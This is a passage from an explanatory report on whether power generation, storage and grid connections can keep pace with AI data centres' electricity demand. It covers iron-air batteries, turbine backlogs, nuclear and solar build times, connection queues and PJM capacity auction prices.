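Wind and solar farms can produce little power for several days in a row, far longer than an ordinary grid battery can supply it. Storage that runs for eight hours or more is still rare. ESS News reports that only 0.5 GW was operating outside China when Volta compiled its 2025 figures, and many of the planned projects would use more lithium-ion batteries.

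The American company Form Energy uses iron instead. Its iron-air battery takes in oxygen and turns iron to rust as it discharges, and charging turns the rust back into iron. The materials are cheap, but the battery is heavier than lithium-ion and wastes more energy.

Whether the waste matters depends on how often the battery runs. This comparison assumes that a lithium-ion system costs $117 per kWh of capacity and that owners pay 10% of a battery's purchase price each year in financing and wear. If lithium-ion returns 90% of the energy put in, iron-air returns 50%, and electricity costs 4 cents per kWh, then charging costs 4.4 cents per kWh delivered for lithium-ion and 8 cents for iron-air.

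| Full discharges a year | Extra charging cost of iron-air, per kWh of storage | How much cheaper iron-air must be to buy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.71 a year | $7 per kWh |
| 350 | $12.40 a year | $124 per kWh |

In daily use, iron-air storage would be uneconomic even if it were free, because it would have to be $124 cheaper than a system that costs $117. If it ran only 20 times a year, it could compete at $110. Inefficient storage can therefore make sense for rare, long shortages, but for little else.

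In February 2026, Google and the utility Xcel Energy announced the largest such project so far, for a data centre in Pine Island, Minnesota. Form's battery there will supply 300 MW and store 30 GWh, enough for 100 hours at full output. The IEA says it is four times larger by energy than the previous record holder. Form told Energy-Storage.News that Xcel and Google wanted several days of storage because the local grid increasingly relies on renewables and faces extreme weather.

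Google, which will pay all the costs of its electric service, says the same agreement adds 1,400 MW of wind and 200 MW of solar. At average US capacity factors, those farms would produce about 520 MW. In calm, dark weather, the battery could replace 58% of that output for four days, with the grid supplying the rest. If the battery returns 50% of the energy used to charge it, recharging it would take 60 GWh, about five days of the farms' output.

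The battery will come too late to help data centres opening in the next two years. Utility Dive reports that Form expects to ship the first modules by the end of 2028. According to Switchgear Magazine, Form's West Virginia factory should be producing 500 MW a year by then. At that rate, Pine Island alone would take more than seven months of output. Form also has little experience at this scale. Spector pointed out in *Gigantic Form Energy battery to power Google data center in Minnesota* that the company was still building its first commercial project when it won the contract.

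## How fast power plants can be built

A solar farm takes a year or two to build. A large gas turbine ordered today would probably not start running until the early 2030s, and the newest American reactors took more than ten years to build. The United States is adding enough power plants to cover the growth in data centres' yearly energy use, but few of them provide firm power, meaning power that is available whenever it is needed.

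| Source | Time to build | US additions planned for 2026 | Chinese additions, January–October 2025 | US capacity factor | Firm? | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Small turbines 1.5–3 years, large ones over 5 | 6.3 GW | 65 GW (all fuel-burning plants, mostly coal) | 58% | Yes | About $3,000 |
| Solar | 1–2 years | 43.4 GW | 253 GW | 24% | No | About $1,500 |
| Wind | 1–3 years | 11.8 GW | 70 GW | 34% | No | About $2,000 |
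| Large nuclear | 5–6 years in China, over 10 in the US | None | 1.5 GW | 91% | Yes | Over $13,000 |

The American additions come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), and the Chinese ones from *Weekly Energy News* by CEEP, a research centre in Beijing. The costs of solar, wind and nuclear are rough US figures. The times for solar and wind cover only construction, and permits and grid connections can take longer.

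### Gas turbines

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. A simple-cycle plant uses only gas turbines. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it produces more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build.

A buyer usually starts by reserving a slot in a turbine manufacturer's production schedule. Germany's Siemens Energy aims to turn reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global. The hardest parts to make are the blades and other castings for the turbine's hottest section. The gas there is hotter than the metal's melting point, so manufacturers cast the blades with internal cooling channels and coat them with heat-resistant ceramic. Noble, who manages turbine research at EPRI, says in *5 year waits and rising costs* that the industry needs more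 castings, factory space and skilled workers, and warns that adding new suppliers too quickly could lead to parts that wear out early.

Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Noble's figures show a similar rise, from 58.2 GW in 2024 to 100.3 GW in 2025, with US buyers accounting for 43%. The number of turbines more than doubled, from 399 to 846, so the average size fell from 146 to 119 MW. But the largest classes still made up over half of the capacity, with only about 118 machines. Most of the turbines on order will not generate electricity before 2028, and the plants opening now use turbines ordered years ago.

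Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, gives figures for the three main manufacturers in mid-2026.

| Manufacturer | Backlog | New in the quarter | Shipped in the quarter | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 20 GW | 3 GW | From 20 to 30 GW a year by 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15 GW | 6 GW | 15–16 GW this year, with more to follow |
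| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines | 10 large turbines | – | Double its 2024 capacity |

At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova would take roughly 5.8 years to work through its 116 GW backlog. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company is taking reservations for 2031, which is consistent with this estimate. At 3 GW a quarter, or 12 GW a year, the backlog would last almost ten years, so the delivery dates depend on GE Vernova raising its output. The company installed over 200 machines in its factories and added nearly 1,000 production workers in 2025, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, and expected output to rise substantially in the third quarter of 2026.

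Other estimates of the wait vary widely. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) puts the wait at Siemens Energy at three years or more. An executive at Mitsubishi Power estimated five years for the industry in *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026). *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives five to seven years. Much of the spread comes from differences in turbine size and manufacturer. Some estimates also cover only the time until delivery, while others include the time to build the rest of the plant.

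Manufacturers could shorten the wait by expanding faster, but they are cautious. Orders in 2025 were the second highest on record, behind the boom of the early 2000s, and the collapse of that boom left the industry with factories it didn't need. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) forecasts that manufacturers' plans will raise annual production by only about 30% by 2030. That is less than GE Vernova's and Mitsubishi's targets imply, perhaps because Luckow counts from a later year or includes slower-growing manufacturers. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said it was too early to tell when customers would commit to 2032 deliveries.

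Siemens Energy is more confident that the boom will last. It told analysts in November that high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Even so, expanding production takes time. Turbomachinery International's *Myth* (2025) points to the industry's loss of experienced staff, underdeveloped factories and supplier bottlenecks.

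Prices have also risen, from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, according to Noble. Figures this high presumably cover a complete plant. The increase adds $1 billion to the cost of a 1 GW plant, which is 2.5% of the cost of a 1 GW AI data centre, so data-centre developers can absorb it more easily than other buyers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said many other customers had put off their decisions because so much capacity was going to US data centres.

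### Gas supplies in 2026

A gas plant also needs fuel, and in 2026 war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied natural gas (LNG) through the Strait of Hormuz. The LNG shipped through the strait in 2025 could have generated about 550 TWh of electricity, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). The IEA estimates that all the world's data centres used less than that in the same year.

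The effect depended on where a country got its gas. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that gas prices in Asia and Europe reached their highest levels since the 2022–23 energy crisis. Average spot prices for electricity in the European Union and Japan were over 30% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, while US wholesale prices barely changed. Several Asian and European countries burned more coal instead of gas, and extra LNG, much of it from North America, eased the shortage.

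The United States produces its own gas and has about half of the world's data centre capacity, so the disruption did little to threaten AI's power supply. AI companies can afford price rises elsewhere. For a European site drawing a constant 1 GW at $80 per MWh, a 30% increase would add about $210 million a year, around 0.5% of the cost of building the site. The IEA reports that high fuel costs and supply disruptions held down electricity use in poorer importing countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh.

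### Solar and wind

Solar farms are quick to build because they consist of many identical panels on simple frames. Crews can work on different sections of a site at once, and an owner can start selling power from the first section before the rest is ready. Wind farms need cranes and larger parts but have the same advantages.

Planning and getting permission can take far longer. Climate Solutions News (2026) reports that 368 power plants opened in the US in the first half of 2026, and that the two largest, both wind farms, had taken almost a decade. Crosier and colleagues list permits, politics and local opposition among the causes of delay.

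Federal policy has made wind and solar projects harder to build. In July 2025 Congress voted to end their main tax credits early. Projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 usually have four years to finish and still claim the credits, but later projects must be running by the end of 2027. This gave developers a strong reason to start before the July deadline, which could keep additions high until about 2030 and then cause a drop. In August 2025 the government ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, a 715 MW offshore wind farm that was mostly complete. A court allowed work to resume a month later.

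Developers' plans tend to be optimistic. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* shows that in mid-2025 they planned to add 64 GW of all types that year. They added 53 GW, or 83%. If they complete the same share of the 86 GW planned for 2026, they will add 71 GW, which would still be a record.

### Turning capacity into output

Suppose a data centre draws a constant 1 GW, or 8.76 TWh a year, and solar panels run at 25% of capacity on average. The solar capacity needed to produce that much is

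8.76 TWh / (8,760 hours × 0.25) = 4 GW

But the panels' output matches the data centre's use only in total over the year. Around noon the panels may produce nearly 4 GW, far more than the data centre can use, and at night they produce nothing. Running the data centre through 14 hours of darkness or weak sun would take 14 GWh of storage, which would cost about $1.6 billion at the 2025 average system price.

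In winter, 4 GW of panels would not be enough. At the 13.1% capacity factor that US solar farms averaged in December 2025, they would produce only 0.52 GW on average. Meeting the whole load in December would take 7.6 GW of panels, before battery losses. At $1,500 per kilowatt, those panels would cost $11.5 billion. Adding storage would bring the total to about $13 billion, roughly what a gigawatt of nuclear power costs. The solar farm would open years sooner and have surplus power to sell in summer, but the data centre would still run short after several cloudy days. A sunnier site would need fewer panels, and a gas plant for the worst weeks would cut the cost considerably.

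### Nuclear power

The quickest way to get more nuclear power is to reopen a closed reactor. In September 2024 the American company Constellation announced that it would restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and sell the power to Microsoft. (A different reactor at the site partly melted down in 1979.) Constellation first promised to reopen the reactor in 2028, then moved the date up to 2027. Restarts can add only a limited amount of power, because few closed American reactors are in good enough condition.

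Operators can also upgrade running reactors with better turbines and other equipment. In 2023 Constellation announced upgrades to its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois that would add about 135 MW by 2029. Upgrades avoid most of the risk of building a new plant, but each adds little power.

Large new reactors add more than 1 GW each but have a poor record in the United States. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and together cost over $30 billion for 2.2 GW. Each reactor is largely custom-built, so a design change or faulty part can hold up thousands of workers. China builds reactors in about half the time, partly because it has kept building similar designs with experienced crews.

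Small modular reactors are meant to reduce this risk by moving more of the work into factories. In May 2025 Ontario approved construction of a 300 MW reactor at Darlington, the first of four, due to be completed by the end of 2030. Such reactors have no commercial record from which to estimate a build rate, so Crosier and colleagues assumed one every four years in their model of Texas.

Together, the restart, the upgrades and the first Darlington reactor would supply 1.27 GW at full output, roughly the facility power of New Carlisle today. Other companies have similar plans, but most new reactors can't open before the 2030s. Developers worldwide began building over 12 GW of reactors in 2025, according to IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Once finished, those reactors would produce about 96 TWh a year at the US capacity factor. By comparison, global nuclear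 output rose by 35 TWh in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*, while solar output rose by 636 TWh.

### Geothermal, fuel cells and fusion

Geothermal plants use underground heat to produce firm power. Conventional ones need natural reservoirs of hot water or steam, which limits where companies can build them. Advanced geothermal companies create their own reservoirs by drilling into hot rock, fracturing it and pumping water through the cracks.

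Fervo Energy, an American advanced geothermal company, has run a 3.5 MW pilot plant in Nevada since 2023. It later promised 100 MW from its Cape Station project in Utah in 2026 and 500 MW by 2028. If Fervo meets those dates and a few competitors follow, advanced geothermal could supply a gigawatt or two by 2030, which would help individual data centres but hardly affect total US supply.

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They avoid the wait for turbines but still need a gas supply. Bloom Energy, the main American manufacturer for data centres, had installed about 1.5 GW by 2025 and planned to double its factories' capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Running those factories at full output from 2027 to 2030 would add 8 GW, much more than advanced geothermal or small reactors are likely to add by then.

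Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 MW from a plant due to start in 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, another American company, plans a 400 MW plant in Virginia for the early 2030s, and in 2025 Google agreed to buy half its output. When the companies signed these contracts, no fusion device had produced more electricity than it used. Even if both plants open on time, fusion will supply almost none of AI's power in 2030.

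### Why high prices don't bring power plants quickly

A power shortage may attract little new supply, even though it should raise prices and encourage investment. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 GW, largely because of data centres. Crosier and colleagues report that PJM's July 2026 auction, which pays plants to be available in that period, attracted only about 0.5 GW of new supply.

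Many plants can't be built quickly enough to meet rising demand, but Crosier and colleagues suggest another reason supply may lag. A new plant lowers the market price of electricity, which reduces what a company earns from the plants it already owns. If those plants earn $1 billion a year and a new one would lower prices by 5%, building it costs the company $50 million a year in lost revenue. The company may therefore stop building while demand is still growing.

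The researchers tested this in a model of Texas in which data centre demand grows by 6 GW a year. With no new plants, the average wholesale price rises from $30 to $60 per MWh in ten years. If plants open at the average rate of the past decade, the price reaches only about $33 after six years, partly because other customers use less as the price rises.

The second result is probably too optimistic. The model adds 5.8 GW of capacity a year and treats solar and wind as if they were always available. Counting them at their average output would reduce the additions to about 3.6 GW a year. However, the investment model exaggerates the disincentive to build, because it has a single investor who owns all the supply. A new company has no revenue from existing plants to protect. Data-centre companies can also sign long fixed-price contracts that protect a new plant's owner from a fall in the market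 price.

### The United States and China

China builds far more power plants than the United States, but the gap is much smaller in energy than in capacity.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All capacity added, 2025 | 53 GW, including 15 GW of batteries | 543 GW |
| Solar capacity added, 2025 | 27 GW | 311 GW |
| Growth in solar output, 2025 | 85 TWh | 336 TWh |
| Growth in total output, year to November 2025 | About 150 TWh | About 420 TWh |

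The Chinese capacity figures come from Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, and the growth in solar output comes from IntelliNews' *Renewables met 100% of global electricity demand growth in 2025*. The last row is calculated from ITK's *Global Electricity Trends*, which uses IEA data.

China added 11 times as much solar capacity as the United States in 2025, but its solar output grew only four times as much, partly because the American capacity figure leaves out rooftop panels. China's panels also produce less relative to their capacity. Its solar output of about 1,180 TWh implies a capacity factor of around 13%, compared with 24% for large American solar farms. This is probably due in part to less sunny sites and to solar farms being switched off when the grid can't use their power.

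Solar growth in China has since slowed sharply. China added over 430 GW of solar and wind in 2025, 22% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), so the 2024 total was about 350 GW. 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that China had 1,330 GW of solar by the end of October 2026. It had added about 130 GW since the end of 2025, roughly half as much as in the same months of 2025. Developers had rushed to finish projects in early 2025, before China ended guaranteed prices for new solar farms. Wind additions held steady at about 70 GW.

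In the United States, solar additions fell from 30.8 GW in 2024 to 27.2 GW in 2025, and developers planned 43.4 GW for 2026. Even if they build all of it, China's total for the first ten months alone will be three times as large.

China also appears to have spare capacity. Its power plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, or 33% of the time, down from 36% a year earlier. Total capacity grew 10.9% over the year, while the output of larger power producers rose only 1.8%, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%*. Much of the decline in running hours comes from new solar and wind farms, which run for fewer hours than coal plants. The output figure also leaves out small rooftop systems. But China is still adding plants that can run at any hour, so a lack of power plants is unlikely to hold back its data centres soon.

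### Set against AI's demand

China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase was about 490 TWh, roughly as much as the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used.

The American comparison is closer. Crosier and colleagues put US data centres' electricity use at just over 200 TWh in 2025, and Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh in 2030. The difference is about 90 TWh a year. At average capacity factors, the plants that developers planned to open in 2026 would produce:

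- solar: 43.4 GW, or 91 TWh a year
- wind: 11.8 GW, or 35 TWh a year
- gas: 6.3 GW, or 32 TWh a year

That comes to 158 TWh, or 131 TWh if developers complete only 83% of their plans. Either figure is well above 90 TWh, although some of the new output will replace plants that close.

Firm power is scarcer. An extra 90 TWh a year is a constant draw of about 10 GW, while the planned gas plants add only 6.3 GW. Closures more than offset that addition, and total US fossil-fuel and nuclear capacity will fall by almost 3.1 GW by mid-2027, according to Electrek's *Renewables’ installed capacity to beat natural gas within a year*. Some owners may delay closures, and Noble reports that coal plants are already staying open longer. Existing gas plants can also run for more hours, and batteries can cover evening peaks. The US is therefore most likely to run short during the limited number of hours when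 demand is high and solar and wind output is low.

More gas plants should open later in the decade. Luckow expects 85 GW in North America by 2030, an average of 17 GW a year from 2026. *The grid will fall short of AI’s power needs* (Irish, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that the United States could need 30–55 GW of additional capacity by then, partly for data centres. Simon Irish runs a reactor company and has an interest in finding a shortfall, but the estimate is McKinsey's. In principle, the gas projects could meet that need if enough turbines arrive on time.

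Global electricity generation grew by about 940 TWh in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. Under the IEA's projection, data centres would need about 93 TWh of extra electricity a year, about a tenth of that increase. If AI capacity instead keeps growing at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, and sites draw an average of 70% of their capacity, the requirement rises quickly.

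| Year | New AI capacity | Extra electricity per year | Share of 2025's growth in world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 GW | 160 TWh | 17% |
| 2027 | 48 GW | 290 TWh | 31% |
| 2028 | 89 GW | 550 TWh | 58% |

The world could probably generate enough electricity for AI through 2027 even on this faster path. By 2028, AI would need more than half of a typical year's growth in world supply, while factories, cars and air conditioners would also be using more. Most turbines ordered now would arrive too late, so the extra electricity would have to come mainly from solar and wind farms, batteries and running existing plants for more hours.

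## Getting connected to the grid

A region can have idle power plants and still be unable to supply a new data centre, because the power lines between them have no spare capacity when demand peaks. In the busiest markets, getting a grid connection takes several times as long as constructing the building. Part of the delay comes from projects that will never be built but hold places in the queue.

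### Why spare power may not reach a data centre

A power line heats up as it carries more current, so every line has a limit. Operators must also make sure that if one line suddenly fails, the others stay within their limits. Suppose two lines of 1,000 MW each supply a city. If one fails, the other has to carry everything, so the city can rely on only 1,000 MW. If the city already uses 900 MW at its yearly peak, the lines can't also supply a 300 MW data centre, even though they are more than half empty and even if plants outside the city have 2,000 MW to spare.

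Full power lines can trap surplus electricity in northern Illinois and keep power out when the area is short of it. A consumer advocate there told Utility Dive that power prices fell below zero last winter because the surplus could not be sent elsewhere. PJM calculated that, without a price cap, reserving power plants for 2028–29 would have cost 40% more in northern Illinois than across its territory as a whole.

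When the grid can't deliver cheap power, operators run more expensive plants closer to the customers. Works in Progress puts the extra cost of this and similar inefficiencies in the United States at $11.5 billion in 2023, up 45% from the year before.

### A connection request, step by step

Power plants and large electricity users wait in separate queues but go through much the same process. A data centre usually applies through its local utility, which reports the new load to the grid operator.

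1. **Application.** The developer gives the location, the power required and the opening date, and usually pays a fee or deposit.
2. **Power-flow study.** Engineers add the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for equipment that would overload.
3. **Upgrade costs.** The operator estimates what it would cost to fix the overloads, and the developer decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage.
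4. **Restudy.** If a project withdraws, the utility may no longer build the upgrades planned for it. Engineers may then have to repeat their studies of projects further back in the queue.
5. **Agreement.** The operator works out the physical connection and its cost, and the developer signs a contract.
6. **Construction.** The utility builds the upgrades and tests the connection.

Restudies make costs hard to predict. In an extreme case, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had opened. Many grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal changes the results less.

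The longest-running data on waits for grid connection is for power plants, whose median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to agreement was 34 months, which suggests that studies and negotiations take longer than construction.

For data centres, Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, compared the time from planning to connection in the main markets.

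| Area | Wait | Capacity operating | Capacity planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 years | 0.9 GW | 0.3 GW |
| Tokyo | 10 years | 1.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Frankfurt | 7 years | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Virginia | 7 years | 11.3 GW | 37.5 GW |
| Atlanta | 5 years | 1.8 GW | 10.0 GW |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | 1.8 GW | 10.0 GW |
| Mumbai | 2 years | 0.8 GW | 1.0 GW |

A data centre typically takes 18–36 months to build. A developer in Virginia who applied for power and started building on the same day would wait at least four years for grid power after the building was finished. In Dallas, the connection and the building would be ready at about the same time. Developers can avoid much of the delay by building where connections are faster, but those places may not stay fast. Planned capacity in Dallas is already more than five times operating capacity.

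### Speculative and duplicate requests

Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have submitted since 2000 to connect power plants to the grid. Some had applied before finding a customer. Others had requested connections for the same project in several places to see which would be cheapest or quickest.

Applying for a grid connection in several places is a sensible strategy when applying is cheap and operators serve requests in the order they arrive. A developer who wants one 500 MW site can apply in five places, which adds 2,500 MW to the queues. The extra requests lengthen the wait, which gives everyone more reason to apply early.

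Queues therefore greatly overstate future demand. In October 2025, developers wanted to connect 143.5 GW of data centres to ERCOT's grid, the main one in Texas, where record demand was 85.9 GW. At the IEA's $40 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would cost $5.7 trillion and need almost three times as much power as all the world's AI chips in late 2026. Most of them can't open soon, if ever. But even if developers withdrew 72% of these requests too, the remaining 40 GW would be nearly half of the grid's record demand.

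PJM's utilities recently lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of power supplies, but after the forecasts fell, analysts at the bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). That would cut the purchase by about 90% without any new power plants. Some of the missing demand was probably speculative, but some developers may also have postponed real projects because they couldn't get power.

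Grid operators are trying to discourage weak requests. In 2025, Great Britain began giving priority to projects that are ready to build, and Germany and Texas did the same in 2026. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 application fee and takes study deposits of $100,000–300,000. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states and wholesale power sales, expects the deposits to deter speculation. They may deter applicants with no financing, but the fee and the largest deposit total $310,000, less than 0.001% of the cost of a 1 GW AI data centre.

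### Transformers and new lines

Even a genuine project with a signed agreement has to wait for equipment. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance travel and lower it near the customer. Manufacturers build the largest ones to order. The average lead times for these transformers and for power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, and the IEA reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for a large transformer.

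New high-voltage lines take longer still, typically four to eight years in advanced economies, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). A line crosses many properties and often several jurisdictions, any of which can delay it. American utilities are also out of practice after about 25 years of little growth in demand, the consultant Rob Gramlich says in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026).

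The cost of extra power lines is modest for data centres but large for other customers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites an electricity cooperative's estimate that about 10 GW of growth in one part of Virginia, mostly from data centres, led to $12 billion of investment in lines across the PJM grid. That is $1,200 per kilowatt, or 3% of the cost of an AI data centre. Other customers object because they may have to pay a share, and could have to pay the whole bill if the data centres don't open.

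### Using less power at the peaks

Utilities size the grid for its busiest hours, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) calculated how much new load the United States could connect if the new users cut back during those hours. The calculation compares demand in every hour of the year with the highest demand the grid already serves:

required cut = existing demand + new load − existing peak

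The new load can run in full whenever it and existing demand add up to less than the grid's peak. Suppose a grid has a 10 GW peak, and demand exceeds 9 GW for only 88 hours a year, averaging 9.25 GW in those hours. A new data centre that draws a constant 1 GW would have to cut its use by an average of 0.25 GW for 88 hours, or 22 GWh. That is 0.25% of the 8,760 GWh it would otherwise use in a year. The researchers looked for the largest load each region could add without that load having to cut more than a given percentage of its annual use.

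If new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the grid across the whole country could take on 76 GW of new demand, about 10% of its combined peak demand. (Song and colleagues mistakenly describe the 0.25% as a share of peak demand.) With cuts of 0.5%, it could take on roughly 100 GW, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. In that case, the data centres would reduce their draw by an average of 25% for about two hours at a time, for a total of under 200 hours a year.

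A 76 GW load with its annual use cut by 0.25% would consume 664 TWh a year, slightly more than Smith and colleagues project for all US data centres in 2030. Existing plants would have to run for more hours to generate that electricity, which would burn more fuel.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats each region as a single pool of power. Spare power in a region doesn't help a data centre if the line supplying it is full, and developers want to build in places like northern Virginia, where the wait is already seven years. Wu and colleagues included line limits in a model of three data centres on a standard test network. Without flexibility, the network could host 4,635 MW of data centres. Postponing non-urgent computing raised this by 21%, moving users' requests between sites raised it by 5%, and doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW. Flexibility therefore still helped with line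 limits included, but a test network can't show how much spare capacity the grid has in a particular American city.

The calculation also assumes that the grid can safely reach its old peak far more often. PJM already expects to have less reserve than it wants in 2028–29, so it might call for cuts more often than the study assumes.

Idle chips are a smaller problem. If a 1 GW data centre costs $40 billion and its owner spreads that over five years, losing 0.25% of the computing wastes about $20 million a year. The loss could be greater if the cuts came when customers were busiest. A company could reduce the loss by pausing training while still answering users, or by running on batteries.

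Many operators may still refuse, because they have promised their customers almost uninterrupted service. Electricity users in general haven't rushed to sell flexibility either. In PJM's July 2026 auction, the demand that users offered to cut fell by 277 MW, to 7,365 MW, although the price was close to its record.

Trials suggest the technology works on a small scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the American company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. This cut was as deep as the average one in the Duke scenario and lasted longer. But the cluster drew less than 1 MW, and Emerald sells the software that controlled it. Its chief executive, Varun Sivaram, also wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article. Wu and colleagues cite stronger evidence that companies can postpone computing across whole fleets of data centres,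 though doing so routinely is easier than guaranteeing a cut whenever the grid needs one.

### New rules for large users

American regulators have started to let data centres connect early if they accept interruptions. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer such a service to data centres built beside power plants while they wait for grid upgrades. In June 2026, it approved a similar SPP service for large users. These users can use it for up to seven years while they secure power supplies and complete the upgrades needed for uninterrupted service.

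Later that month, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. FERC asked them to address:

- faster applications and studies
- who pays for upgrades
- data centres that share a site with a power plant
- services for users who can cut their demand
- joint studies of power plants and the large users they will supply

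The operators filed their proposals on 16 November, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review. That would be a big improvement if PJM kept to the schedule, but it wouldn't shorten the construction that follows.

Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) describes an earlier PJM plan that would have let data centres connect without bringing new power supplies if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of it on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC regulates transmission, while states regulate sales to final customers, so neither can easily decide alone which customers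 lose power first.

Texas has more freedom because FERC has little authority over its main grid. ERCOT connects power plants before all the upgrades are finished and tells them to reduce output when lines are full, which it calls "connect and manage". This is a large part of why its queue for power plants moves faster than any other American operator's. Other operators offer a similar option, but the developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues have chosen to wait for full service, because only full service qualifies a plant to be paid for being available at peak times. ERCOT doesn't make these payments.

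Texas screens out duplicate connection requests from large users, penalises delayed projects and charges data centres for part of the grid upgrades. It gives priority to large users that bring their own power. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 MW or more to disclose duplicate requests and lets the grid operator disconnect these users in an emergency.

### Capacity auctions and electricity prices

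PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve to decide how much future supply to pay for in its auctions. It then accepts the cheapest offers. Every accepted plant gets the same price for each megawatt it can reliably supply, so a small shortage raises the payment to all of them. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator.

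| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 (capped) | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 (capped) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 (capped) | $16.4 billion |

Without the cap, the latest price would have been about $555 and the total $29.7 billion. At the capped price, a 1 GW data centre would pay only about $119 million a year for a gigawatt of capacity, or 0.3% of its construction cost. Spread across the 67 million people in PJM's territory, the total rose from about $33 to $245 per person, although businesses pay part of it and long-term contracts protect some customers.

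The latest auction still fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's requirement, leaving a reserve of 14.7% instead of the 20% target. PJM (2026) says this doesn't necessarily mean it will fail to meet demand, but it will have less margin for error. The next auction is due in December 2026.

PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, blames data centres for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions, and for 38% of the cost of the latest one (Utility Dive). Of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for projects that hadn't been built (Utility Dive). Customers are therefore paying to reserve power for some projects that may never open.

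Lahvis and colleagues agree that data centres are the main cause of the risk to supply, but they also blame slow permits, equipment shortages and uncertainty about future auction rules for discouraging new plants. Works in Progress places more emphasis on the queue for grid connections. It calculates that the 2025–26 auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had been connected.

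When supply barely meets demand, either removing data centres or adding power plants would lower the price sharply, so each explanation can account for a large part of the increase, and their shares needn't add up to 100%. The monitor's figure is a fair estimate of what the auctions would have cost without data centres, but it doesn't show that data centres alone caused the shortage.

An analysis cited by Song and colleagues found that data centres raised average US wholesale electricity prices by 2–6% between 2021 and 2025. Feng and You of Cornell University found much larger local effects in 2025, of nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas, according to Arshad. Wholesale power makes up 30–50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6–10% if the supplier passed it on in full. Feng and You also estimate that data centres paid only 38% of the infrastructure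 costs that their growth caused on four grids.

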